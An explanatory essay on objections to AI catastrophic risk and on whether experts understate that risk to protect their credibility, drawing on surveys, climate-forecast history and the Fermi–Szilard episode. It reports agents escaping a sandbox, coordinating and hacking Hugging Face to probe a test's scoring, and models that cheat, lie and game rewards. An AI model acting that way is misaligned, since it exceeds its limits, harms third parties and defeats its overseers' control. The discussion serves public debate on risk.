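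### Thirty-five objections

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes the panel's report and sorts the objections to worrying about AI into six classes.

| Class | Objections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | 5 | Superintelligence is too far off |
| Technical | 13 | People can always switch a machine off |
| AI safety | 5 | Nobody can do useful safety work yet |
| Ethical | 4 | If machines are smarter, let them win |
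| Bias | 6 | Raising the alarm would endanger research funding |
| Miscellaneous | 2 | Regulation will prevent problems |

Only two of the 35 directly deny that superintelligence or self-improvement is possible. Most of the rest concern whether powerful AI would be dangerous, whether anyone can do anything about it, or whether other problems matter more.

Yampolskiy thinks malicious use is the best answer to sceptics, because someone could deliberately build a dangerous AI however careful everyone else was. That shows some risk exists, but not how large it is. He also compares sceptics to people who deny climate change, which is unfair to many of them. Climate scientists have long temperature records, while the consensus he appeals to is mainly among people who chose to work on AI safety. He concedes that the evidence about future superintelligent systems is weaker, so he calls doubt about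 them scepticism rather than denial.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey with the same main title, groups the objections by the mistake each one supposedly makes, such as assuming that there is plenty of time. This takes for granted that the objections are mistaken, but some of the common ones are stronger than this implies.

### "It is too far off"

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning team, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The danger being far off is only part of the best case for waiting. If nobody knows what a dangerous machine will look like, early safety work may also guard against the wrong thing. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who likened designing safety mechanisms for AGI to engineering airbags before anyone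 has thought of cars.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, answers such objections in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reproduce his reply to the Mars comparison, which is that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but we are already devoting enormous resources to making AI more capable. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat.

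This argument works against Ng, because when to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as how far away the danger is, and nobody knows how long it will take to make a very capable AI safe. It works less well against Littman, because starting early helps only if the early work turns out to be useful. But his objection is much weaker now than when he made it, because researchers can now study real systems that cheat or evade restrictions.

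Yampolskiy has a weaker reply to people who think superintelligence is almost impossible. He says even the tiniest probability, multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, counts against scepticism. By that reasoning, people should spend everything they have on preventing any catastrophe anyone can imagine. The case for preparing is much stronger if the probability isn't tiny.

Some informed people now think it is large. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. They could both be wrong, and Wang's company has products to sell. But anyone who calls the danger distant now has to defend a claim that most listeners would have taken for granted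 in Ng's day.

### "Just switch it off"

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Popular Science* in 2018 that people could disable a superintelligent machine. His answer to the idea of a doomsday computer was "Don't build one." The argument is stronger than it sounds, because the most capable AI systems run in large data centres with known owners, and they stop if somebody cuts the power. Companies can also decide not to proceed. OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 that it would not release its latest model over safety concerns, as Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*.

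Yampolskiy replies that people can't simply turn off computer viruses, even though these are malicious programs with very low ability. The comparison is imperfect because a virus can hide on any laptop, while a leading model needs racks of specialised chips. To survive a shutdown, an AI would have to copy itself to suitable machines elsewhere, or persuade or pay people to keep it running.

But there are also more ordinary obstacles to switching off an AI system, which don't require superintelligence. First, somebody has to notice that the system is misbehaving. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026, OpenAI found out only because the victim told it. Second, if hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on a system, turning it off will do damage, so the people in charge will hesitate.

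Russell argues that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, since a robot told to fetch coffee can't do it once it is off. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine might think its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is then worth 2 points on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and switching itself off is worth nothing. If the machine lets its owner decide, and the owner switches it off only when the plan is bad, the average is 6 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0), so the machine does best by leaving the decision to its owner.

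The benefit disappears if the machine is certain about its goal, and shrinks if it estimates that its owner has poor judgment. Companies don't build today's language models around such a calculation, so Russell's proposal is a research direction that doesn't yet protect anyone. For now, the sceptics' remedy works for a system that people watch closely and haven't come to depend on.

### "Intelligence brings no wish to dominate"

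LeCun denies that a machine would have any desire to resist. In a post that Yampolskiy quotes, he says that people evolved the drive to control resources and influence others because it helped them survive, and that engineers have no reason to build it into AI. Some people imagine a robot that destroys everything in its path to fetch a cup of coffee. LeCun replies that its designers would have to be extremely talented to build it and extremely careless to leave out the obvious safeguards.

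Pinker has mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination", a phrase that readers discuss under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. In September 2026, he declined Scott Alexander's challenge to a public debate on AI and wrote an open letter instead. In it he again argued that doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家, in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. The writer Alexander Kruel adds that each new AI has to be better than its competitors at understanding and doing what people mean, or nobody will buy it.

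Proponents answer with instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means. Money, computing power and not being switched off are useful for almost any purpose, so a capable system could pursue them even if it didn't value power for its own sake. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, implies that greater intelligence wouldn't make a machine kind.

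These ideas show that a machine could be dangerous without anything like human ambition, but they don't show that real systems will seek power to an extreme. The coffee robot wrecks the house only if coffee is its only goal. Engineers can train a system to take other things into account, though how reliably they can do so is an open question.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks developers can't yet reliably make AI do what people want. As summarised in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, Kruel's market is only a partial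 safeguard, because customers reward a product that seems to do what they want, and they can't always tell whether it does.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of a closed test environment. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they found ways to communicate and coordinate. They then hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, and some of OpenAI's own systems. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model OpenAI later held back had also failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal trials.

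The Hugging Face attack shows that AI systems well short of superintelligence can cooperate to act outside their limits without their owner noticing. The agents apparently broke in because it helped them with a test, which is the sort of behaviour we would expect from instrumental convergence. The attack also counts against LeCun's confidence in obvious safeguards, because OpenAI's safeguards failed even though its engineers are very capable.

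The attack doesn't show that AI systems want to harm people or take over. Christiano thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, but he says the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to seize full control. The attack also doesn't show how often such incidents happen, because that depends on how many similar tests ended without trouble. It provides even less evidence about the probability of a catastrophe.

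People who accept the facts of the attack disagree about its significance. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, thinks we may already have something like AGI. But in Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he puts extinction by AI in the same category as an alien landing, and says that people fear it mainly because of science fiction. Films may well explain why people find the idea vivid, but that has no bearing on whether it is true.

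TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* calls the breach "extremely bad" but blames poor computer security, and argues that language models cannot decide to wipe out humanity because they have no minds. Yampolskiy answers such arguments by saying that the danger depends on what a system does, whether or not it is conscious. The break-in at Hugging Face happened whether or not the agents have minds. Weak security makes their success less impressive, but many other organisations have weak security too, so capable agents would find other targets.

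### "It distracts from present harms"

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, but it didn't rule out a catastrophe. This objection is about what to discuss first, so unlike the others, it could be correct even if the danger is real.

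The simplest version is that attention is limited, so worrying about extinction leaves people less concerned about biased software, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this at the University of Zurich with three online experiments. They recruited 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

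The researchers took real news headlines and opening paragraphs and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. One group read five items about existential threats, another five about immediate harms, and a third five about benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Later experiments also asked how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

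Reading about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. Every group in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

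One result does point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run. The effect didn't recur in the larger third experiment, where the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance.

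The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't stop people from caring about present harms. They don't show what happens after years of such coverage, or how legislators, newspapers and research funders divide their time and money. Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's announcement that the public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

Critics also make versions of this complaint that the experiments didn't test. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* argues that the more people talk about what AI might decide to do, the less they talk about what its makers are choosing to do now, which suits the makers. This complaint about responsibility has some force whenever a company describes its own product's behaviour as if it had no control over it. But many people who fear a catastrophe want governments to hold AI companies responsible, so the fear doesn't have to excuse anyone.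 Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* similarly says critics should challenge how the industry frames the debate, and not just its probabilities. That may improve the debate, but somebody still has to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

Pinker has also argued that a "drumbeat of doom" makes people give up. A passage quoted in *A detailed critique of one section* cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that the world's future looked grim and so they had to focus on looking after themselves and those they loved. The two attitudes went together in the survey, but that doesn't show that warnings cause resignation. Some warnings also come with a plan for avoiding the disaster.

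Pinker now admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them, according to IT之家. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously, and recommends careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control. He rejects the idea of a machine takeover, but he accepts at least one route to disaster, because a large enough biological attack would be a civilisation-scale catastrophe.

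### Speed, scale and direction

Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, thinks most good sceptical arguments leave much of the view they criticise intact. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he describes a "superintelligence perspective" with three parts: within a few years AI will automate most AI research and speed it up dramatically, superintelligence will quickly follow, and it will transform the world very soon after. Each part combines a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast and how far it will go.

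Williams is broadly sympathetic to what he calls responsible scepticism, which accepts the rapid progress of recent years but doubts all three parts. One reason for the doubt, which Thorstad also gave, is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Pinker made a related complaint, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), that people who fear AI build long chains of reasoning out of dubious assumptions.

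Predictions that depend on a long chain of events do deserve suspicion. If a catastrophe requires ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all ten happening is about 11%. But few people would board a plane with an 11% chance of crashing. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, gives a similar figure, above 10%, for the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade. Pinker's argument is also weaker if there are several routes to disaster, because blocking one would leave the others open.

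Williams concludes that no sceptical argument he knows of is decisive, so sceptics have to allow that proponents of the singularity might be right, and governments should take that possibility into account. He adds that even the strongest sceptical arguments dispute only the speed and scale of the change. Self-improvement may be slower than proponents expect, superintelligence more uneven, and the transformation more gradual, but AI would still be developing in the direction they predict.

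The arguments about diminishing returns fit this description well. In the earlier worked example, diminishing returns prevent an explosion, but software still becomes a thousand times more efficient in about 25 years. Williams himself says in Mounk's interview *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us* that he expects a technological revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution and much faster.

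But all three parts of the superintelligence perspective are about what AI will be able to do and how much it will change, not whether people will lose control of it. Kaplan can therefore accept the direction of progress and still reject the danger. The speed of progress also affects the danger directly. If AI takes 25 years to become vastly more capable, people can learn from smaller failures and pass laws in response, but if it takes 18 months, they will probably have to get most things right the first time.

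### Steady progress

Noah Smith thinks the debate about an intelligence explosion matters less than its participants believe. He argues on Noahpinion that if an explosion is possible, slowing AI down will only postpone it. Halving the rate of progress might move it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could arrange one. He may dismiss the delay too quickly, since two to five years is a long time in this field.

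His other argument is more persuasive. AI's rapid progress since 2023 isn't an intelligence explosion, he says, but if it continues at the same rate, AI will become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. He also doubts that smooth progress in AI would mean smooth change in the economy. Businesses tend to adopt a technology once it is useful enough to pay for itself, and it then changes their industry quickly. He cites studies that found this pattern with electrification and with computer-controlled machines. AI could pass that point in one occupation after another even if its test scores rose at a constant rate.

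Scott Alexander's case for worrying doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion either. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he argues only that each generation of AI will be more intelligent than the last and that AI will at some point surpass people. According to Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Steady improvement alone doesn't justify that estimate, which also depends on how likely people are to lose control of the machines.

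Smith goes too far when he says it isn't obvious that an explosion would be more dangerous than rapid steady progress. He accepts that if progress is steady, slowing it down could help safety research keep up, whereas an explosion would outpace it immediately. So by his own account, people have a better chance of staying in control without an explosion. They would still have to use the time well, and the July attack suggests that even a leading company may be slow to notice what its own systems are doing.

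## Do experts play down AI risk to protect their credibility?

Slower progress gives people time to prepare only if they know what to prepare for, and most people learn that from experts. Some proponents think experts understate the danger because researchers who talk about machines wiping out humanity sound like cranks. Credibility bias, also called respectability bias, is the tendency to understate or avoid a claim because holding it would damage one's reputation. Neither name is a standard term in psychology, but researchers have studied parts of this tendency under other names. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give survey answers that make one look good, and the economist Timur Kuran uses "preference falsification" for misstating one's views in public under social pressure.

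### How reputation could lower an estimate

An expert can understate her concern. If she privately thinks a catastrophe is 20% likely, she may tell a journalist that the risk is "not zero". She can also say nothing, which doesn't require her to mislead anyone, though listeners can't tell her silence from a lack of concern.

She may even understate the risk while trying to be careful. If she thinks it is somewhere between 1% and 30%, she may publish 1% because it feels conservative, and readers will then take it for her best guess.

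In all these cases the expert knows her own opinion, but reputation can also affect what she believes. If an idea sounds absurd, a busy researcher may never read the arguments for it, because nobody she respects will think less of her for ignoring them. She can then say sincerely that she sees no reason to worry.

Researchers also draw conclusions from one another's silence, which can lead to what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Suppose 40 of the 100 people in a department are worried about AI but only four say so. A newcomer who takes silence for disagreement will think that 96 of her colleagues have considered the danger and dismissed it, so she will probably keep quiet too.

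An anonymous survey would reveal the opinions of the 36 who are worried but silent. It would not help with researchers who have never examined the question, because they are not hiding an opinion.

### What a false alarm costs the person who raises it

An expert might keep quiet about a risk she takes seriously to protect her reputation. Suppose she thinks a disaster is 10% likely. If she warns people and nothing happens, she loses 1 unit of reputation. If she stays silent and the disaster happens, she loses C units. Her expected loss is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if she warns people and 0.1 × C if she stays silent, so warning is better for her reputation only if C exceeds 9. For a disaster with probability p, C has to exceed (1 − p)/p.

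| Probability the expert gives | C needed if people will certainly blame her | C needed if there is a 50% chance that nobody will |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 198 |
| 10% | 9 | 18 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |

The last column matters because a catastrophe may kill everyone, leaving nobody to assign blame, and in that case no value of C is large enough. Smaller disasters can have a similar effect, since people rarely blame one expert when thousands of her colleagues were silent too.

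The public would want her to warn them of much less likely disasters. If a missed warning does the public a thousand times as much harm as a false alarm, people should want to hear about any disaster that is more than about 0.1% likely. An expert whose C is 9 would mention only those more than 10% likely.

The calculation assumes that people treat a warning as a mistake whenever nothing happens, although a 10% risk should come to nothing nine times out of ten. It also assumes that the expert is penalized only when the forecast fails. A warning about the next fifty years can't fail soon, so she is more likely to lose credibility now for sounding odd, even if she is right. Her loss of 1 unit is then certain, so C has to exceed 10 instead of 9.

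More importantly, the calculation leaves out what experts care about besides reputation, including their own survival and their children's. The penalties also depend on the audience, since an expert who dismisses the danger may lose reputation among people who are already worried. The calculation therefore shows that some experts have a motive to stay silent, but not how many act on it.

### What researchers say about their own change of mind

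The most detailed first-hand account is Bengio's August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it was published and understood the argument that a machine whose goals differ from ours could be dangerous. But he still felt good about his own work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to misuse and catastrophe. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that AI would bring great benefits long before then. Like Littman, he also thought it was hard to design safety mechanisms for systems nobody had built yet.

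When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. Within a month or two it had impressed him, and he became 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive within 5 to 20 years. He then signed a public letter calling for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

Bengio's explanation is mainly about self-image. He had built his career and identity around the idea that his research did good, and he found it painful to think that this research might do great harm. He mentions reputation only briefly, writing that it is difficult to accept having been wrong "for ourselves and in the eyes of others". His essay is good evidence that a leading researcher can understand an argument for years without letting it affect his work, but weak evidence that fear for his credibility was the reason. Part of his change of mind was ordinary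 learning, since ChatGPT gave him reason to revise his AI timeline.

In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio says he did not take the arguments seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. A sceptic could answer that neither love for a grandchild nor professional pride is evidence about AI. Bengio would probably accept that, because his essay warns people on both sides, including himself, about confirmation bias and self-serving beliefs.

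Hinton also changed his view in 2023. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. His argument was technical and had nothing to do with reputation. As Bengio summarises a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge that May, computers calculate exactly and can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than people can, so a machine built on the same principles as human intelligence would surpass it. Hinton did say he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company. Concern for an employer is a reason to stay silent, but it is different from the fear of looking foolish.

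In *Facing ai extinction*, a 2023 magazine column, the AI researcher David Krueger blames the culture of his field much more directly. He once assumed that other researchers had good reasons for not worrying about extinction, but after ten years in the field he had concluded that the main reasons were cultural and historical. AI had disappointed people several times, so by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence and were working on narrower tasks such as driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction, though in Krueger's experience it was often the researchers who didn't know the arguments.

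Krueger has also said that when Russell began to speak publicly about the danger in 2013, people around Krueger wrote Russell off, despite his textbook, as representing an outdated approach to AI. By about 2016, he recalled, they were more polite. When strangers at conferences asked Krueger what he worked on, he would answer that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, and they would say that was cool and then describe their own research. Krueger felt that people were changing the subject as they might with a cult member.

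Someone with an unpopular opinion can easily see how others react to it, but not why. The strangers may have feared looking foolish, or they may have heard the arguments and found them weak. Some may have been more interested in talking about computer vision. Krueger's experience is better evidence that his views hurt him socially than that other people secretly agreed with him.

His column also mentions a 2023 White House briefing at which a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that "literally everyone on Earth will die" because of AI. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, couldn't suppress her laughter. She is not an AI expert, so her reaction isn't evidence of what experts believed. But any scientist considering raising the subject with the government could see what reaction to expect.

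### The argument over Carlsmith's 5%

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith shared a draft report on whether AI systems might seek power and escape human control. He divided the argument into six premises, estimated the probability of each, and multiplied the probabilities to get about a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

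One reader replied that people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, had a record of publishing low numbers about AI. His example was Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 was choosing which causes a large charitable funder should support. Karnofsky wrote that there was "at least" a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. That was enough to justify the grants he had in mind, but people would remember the lowest number he considered reasonable and never learn his actual estimate.

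The reader's other example was the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 estimated a 1% to 10% risk of a severe catastrophe from AI within a century. He believed at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would have given more than 10%. Another participant doubted this and offered to bet on it. In a survey of safety researchers in early 2021, 91% of respondents put the probability of a similar outcome at 10% or more, though more worried researchers may have been more likely to respond.

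Carlsmith replied that choosing what to prepare for is different from giving a best guess. He agreed that people should pay attention to the higher estimates when they prepare. But he said an author shouldn't lower a best guess to avoid looking alarmist or raise it to be safe, and that he had tried to do neither. He had also given a range, from 0.1% to 40%. This is a good defence against the complaint about Karnofsky, because readers who see the whole range can't mistake its lowest figure for the author's opinion.

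Carlsmith also denied that safety researchers were in the same position as climate scientists, because people who already think AI is dangerous are the most likely to choose safety work. Suppose many people make honest but unreliable estimates of the risk, and these average 5%. Someone whose estimate is 30% is much more likely to make AI safety her career than someone whose estimate is 1%. A survey of the field will then produce an average well above 5%, even though nobody is exaggerating. Another participant pointed out that correcting for who enters the field could also mean raising the estimate, if people joined early because they were better at recognising the danger.

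One participant summarized the estimates as roughly 3% from Carlsmith and several other sources, and roughly 30% from safety researchers. He thought the two groups differed in the direction of their likely biases, since people with low estimates protect the credibility of their name or field, and people with high estimates have selected themselves for concern. That seems fair, but it means we can't use the gap to measure either bias. The exchange shows that people who took the danger seriously were aware of a pressure to publish low figures, but not that this pressure lowered Carlsmith's estimate.

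### Two meanings of "conservative"

Some of this disagreement is about what it means to be cautious. In 2001 Yudkowsky illustrated this with a toll bridge. A conservative revenue forecast assumes that half as many people as expected will drive across, while a conservative design assumes that ten times as many as expected will, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. If the engineers used the forecast's figure, the bridge might collapse.

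The physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi disagreed in the same way in 1939. Scientists had just found that a uranium nucleus can split and release energy. A bomb would be possible only if each split released enough neutrons to split further nuclei, in a chain reaction. Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* that he tried to persuade Fermi to keep their work secret. Fermi first responded "Nuts!" and then explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility. When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said 10%, and Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if people may die of it.

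According to Leo Szilard, he and Enrico Fermi both wanted to be conservative about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the reaction would happen and taking precautions. In March 1939, working separately, each found that uranium releases about two neutrons for every one it absorbs. A French team under Frédéric Joliot-Curie found the same, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history. Fermi still wanted to publish. Szilard wanted to wait, but the attempt to keep the results secret largely failed when Joliot-Curie refused to join it.

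Fermi's 10% matches the figure in the calculation above, but there is little sign that he was protecting his reputation. He gave his number as soon as Rabi asked for it, and he and Szilard disagreed about what a 10% chance required them to do. However, Szilard later said that most scientists' real fear is making fools of themselves, and he admired Einstein for not having that fear.

The story has limits as evidence. Szilard is the one telling it, and people repeat it because the chain reaction worked. They rarely repeat stories about 10% dangers that came to nothing. Physicists could also settle the question within months with a safe experiment. Krueger notes that no safe experiment can show for certain whether an AI system will kill everyone, and he thinks this is one reason people dismiss the concern. If no such experiment is possible, forecasters and engineers could disagree about AI for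 much longer than Fermi and Szilard did about uranium.

### Climate science and "least drama"

Climate science offers a better test, because scientists have published many forecasts about a large danger and can compare them with what happened. James Hansen, a climate modeller at NASA, suggested in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007) that his colleagues' "scientific reticence" was keeping the public from hearing about a potentially large rise in sea level. He proposed that a panel of leading scientists hear the evidence and promptly publish a report in plain language. He accepted that caution has its merits and may be a consequence of scientific method, but warned that too much of it could lock in future disasters.

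Hansen had lost funding for speaking out. In *Climate Catastrophe* (2007), written for *New Scientist*, he recalls that after he published a 1981 paper on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and specifically criticised parts of the paper. Losing funding is a much more definite penalty than a puzzled look at a conference. His colleagues reacted more mildly. An article on BioEd Online reports that some were uncomfortable with what they saw as his impatience with science's inherent caution, but it also calls his credentials flawless, so his outspokenness had not ruined his reputation.

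In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) looked for a general pattern by reviewing earlier studies that had compared later observations with the projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. They also drew on interviews that two of them had held between 2008 and 2011 with scientists who studied or assessed the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet.

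The review found that the projections had usually been about right or too low. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Summer sea ice in the Arctic shrank faster than any of the models had simulated. Temperatures roughly matched the forecasts, and the IPCC's statements about hurricanes were close to the views of other experts. None of the projections included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

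Brysse and colleagues call this pattern "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that a general fear of being wrong can't explain it, because that would make scientists as wary of underestimating as of overestimating. Scientists must therefore fear raising a false alarm more than missing a danger. In other words, C is too small.

That fear might come from episodes like NASA's Arctic ozone warning. In February 1992 NASA scientists found high levels of a chlorine compound that destroys ozone, and warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, so the cloud particles on which the reactions take place did not form, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".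 Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough.

In the interviews, two scientists came close to describing credibility bias. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses were worse than the ones in the report for many of the IPCC's recent scenarios. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, said that each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He put this down partly to the fossil fuel industry's attacks on Ben Santer, a lead author of the 1995 report. If Shanklin is right, scientists' private estimates were worse than the published ones, as we would expect from credibility bias. But he was describing other people's opinions from memory, and nobody had recorded them at the time.

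A group can also reach a low figure without anybody hiding an opinion. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, new observations had shown that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than models predicted. The panel did not trust the models and had no accepted replacement, so its sea-level projection left out future changes in ice flow. It projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, with a caveat explaining the omission. Soon afterwards, individual scientists produced estimates as high as two metres.

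Several of the authors defended the decision as the best possible at the time, and they may be right. But leaving out an effect that nobody can calculate amounts to assuming it will be zero. People make the same assumption when they estimate the harm from AI but leave out loss of control because there is no good model of it.

Brysse and colleagues think the bias comes mainly from scientists' own values rather than from outside attacks. Scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, they argue, so a dramatic conclusion has to meet a higher standard of proof. Scientists behave similarly when nobody is attacking them. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, although no industry had a stake in the answer. One palaeontologist said that his colleagues preferred whichever explanation caused the "minimum astonishment". If Brysse and colleagues are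 right, protecting scientists from political attacks wouldn't remove the bias.

### How strong is the climate evidence?

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. rejected the review's conclusion, though the review included his own 2008 comparison. In *Science is the Shortcut* (2013), he counted 11 predictions in the review and judged five accurate, five too low and one too high. He pointed out that the IPCC's 2007 report alone contained 2,744 findings, and that anyone could pick a few that supported a different conclusion. Robert Watson, a former IPCC chair, said in 2010 that the mistakes found in that report all appeared to overstate the effects of climate change.

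Pielke counts more low forecasts than high ones, but the imbalance could easily be chance. If each miss were equally likely to be high or low, at least five out of six would be low about 11% of the time. Brysse and colleagues also report that the IPCC's 1990 temperature forecast, which Pielke counts as accurate, was too high. If it is counted as a high miss, five of seven misses are low, and chance would produce at least that many about 23% of the time. The misses aren't independent either, since three of the low ones are about ice and sea level or depend partly on them. The statistical evidence for a general bias is therefore weak, and the study's interviews are more interesting.

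Pielke was asked to step down from the editorial board of the journal that had published the study five days after he published his critique. Pielke (2013) called the timing "interesting", but it doesn't prove that the critique was the reason. If it was, a scientist was penalized for doubting that his colleagues were too cautious, so not all the pressure in climate science was toward understating risk.

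### When warning becomes respectable

The evidence about AI has a similar selection problem. Bengio, Hinton and Krueger all came to think the danger is serious, so they see their earlier calm, or their colleagues', as a mistake that needs explaining. A researcher who found the same arguments weak in 2015 and still does has no reason to write an essay about ignoring the danger. People who changed their minds may be right about their own motives, but their accounts can't show how common those motives are among people who didn't.

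Even if experts understate their beliefs about AI risk, those beliefs could still be wrong. If researchers put the risk at 5% in public and 15% in private, we should raise our estimate of what they believe. How much we should raise our own estimate of the risk depends on how much they know about a kind of event that has never happened.

The reputational risk of speaking out has also changed. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that in 2015 anyone who seriously expected superintelligence to destroy the world met with puzzled looks and little sympathy. It describes the subject as mainstream today, at least in tech circles. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has publicly put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and he remains one of the most influential people in the industry.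 The researchers who warned in September 2026 of an intelligence explosion included OpenAI's chief scientist.

In some circles, doubting AI risk may now hurt a person's reputation more than raising the alarm. The same supplement guesses that some executives talk about the danger partly because dismissing it altogether would make them look stupid in front of some of their friends. It also suspects that even in 2015 a talented executive could attract attention and tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a world-ending issue. The supplement is strongly committed to one side, and these are guesses about other people's thoughts, but they count against the idea that concern for reputation always lowers risk estimates. Elsewhere, raising the alarm probably still damages credibility. By Kaplan's comparison, someone who tells his audience that AI may cause human extinction is still talking about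 something like an alien landing.

If experts had been understating AI risk to protect their credibility, their estimates should have risen when warnings became respectable. Many did rise after 2022, but ChatGPT had just given people new evidence about AI as well as making the subject easier to raise. The rise therefore doesn't show how much of the experts' earlier calm was meant to protect their credibility.

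### How to measure the bias

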